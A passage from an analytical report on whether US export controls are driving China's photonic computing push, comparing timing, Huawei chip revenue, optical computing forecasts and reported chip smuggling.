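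The timing of China's photonic programme is ambiguous evidence for the claim that US export controls are driving it. Shanghai's photonic computing laboratory opened in June 2026, after the United States introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022. But Lightelligence dates from 2017, and the five-year plan that called for photonic laboratories began in 2021. American investors have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into similar companies without facing any shortage caused by export controls, so the AI boom could explain much of the growth in both countries.

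A better test would compare the change in Chinese spending on alternative hardware with the change elsewhere:

effect of controls ≈ (China after − China before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

The comparison could use investment, patents or the number of researchers. It would still be imperfect, because China's industrial policy changed over the same years and spending elsewhere may also respond to the controls.

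The figures suggest that any extra effort has gone mostly into conventional chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, around 700 times the $17 million that Frost & Sullivan forecasts for optical computing in China. Revenue is a poor measure of research spending, but the difference is very large. The clearest short-term response to tighter controls has been smuggling. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier rules.

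Even a substantial push towards alternatives would add little to the risk. If the controls raised the chance of a hardware shift from 10% to 15%, the illustrative product would rise from 1.5% to about 2.3%.
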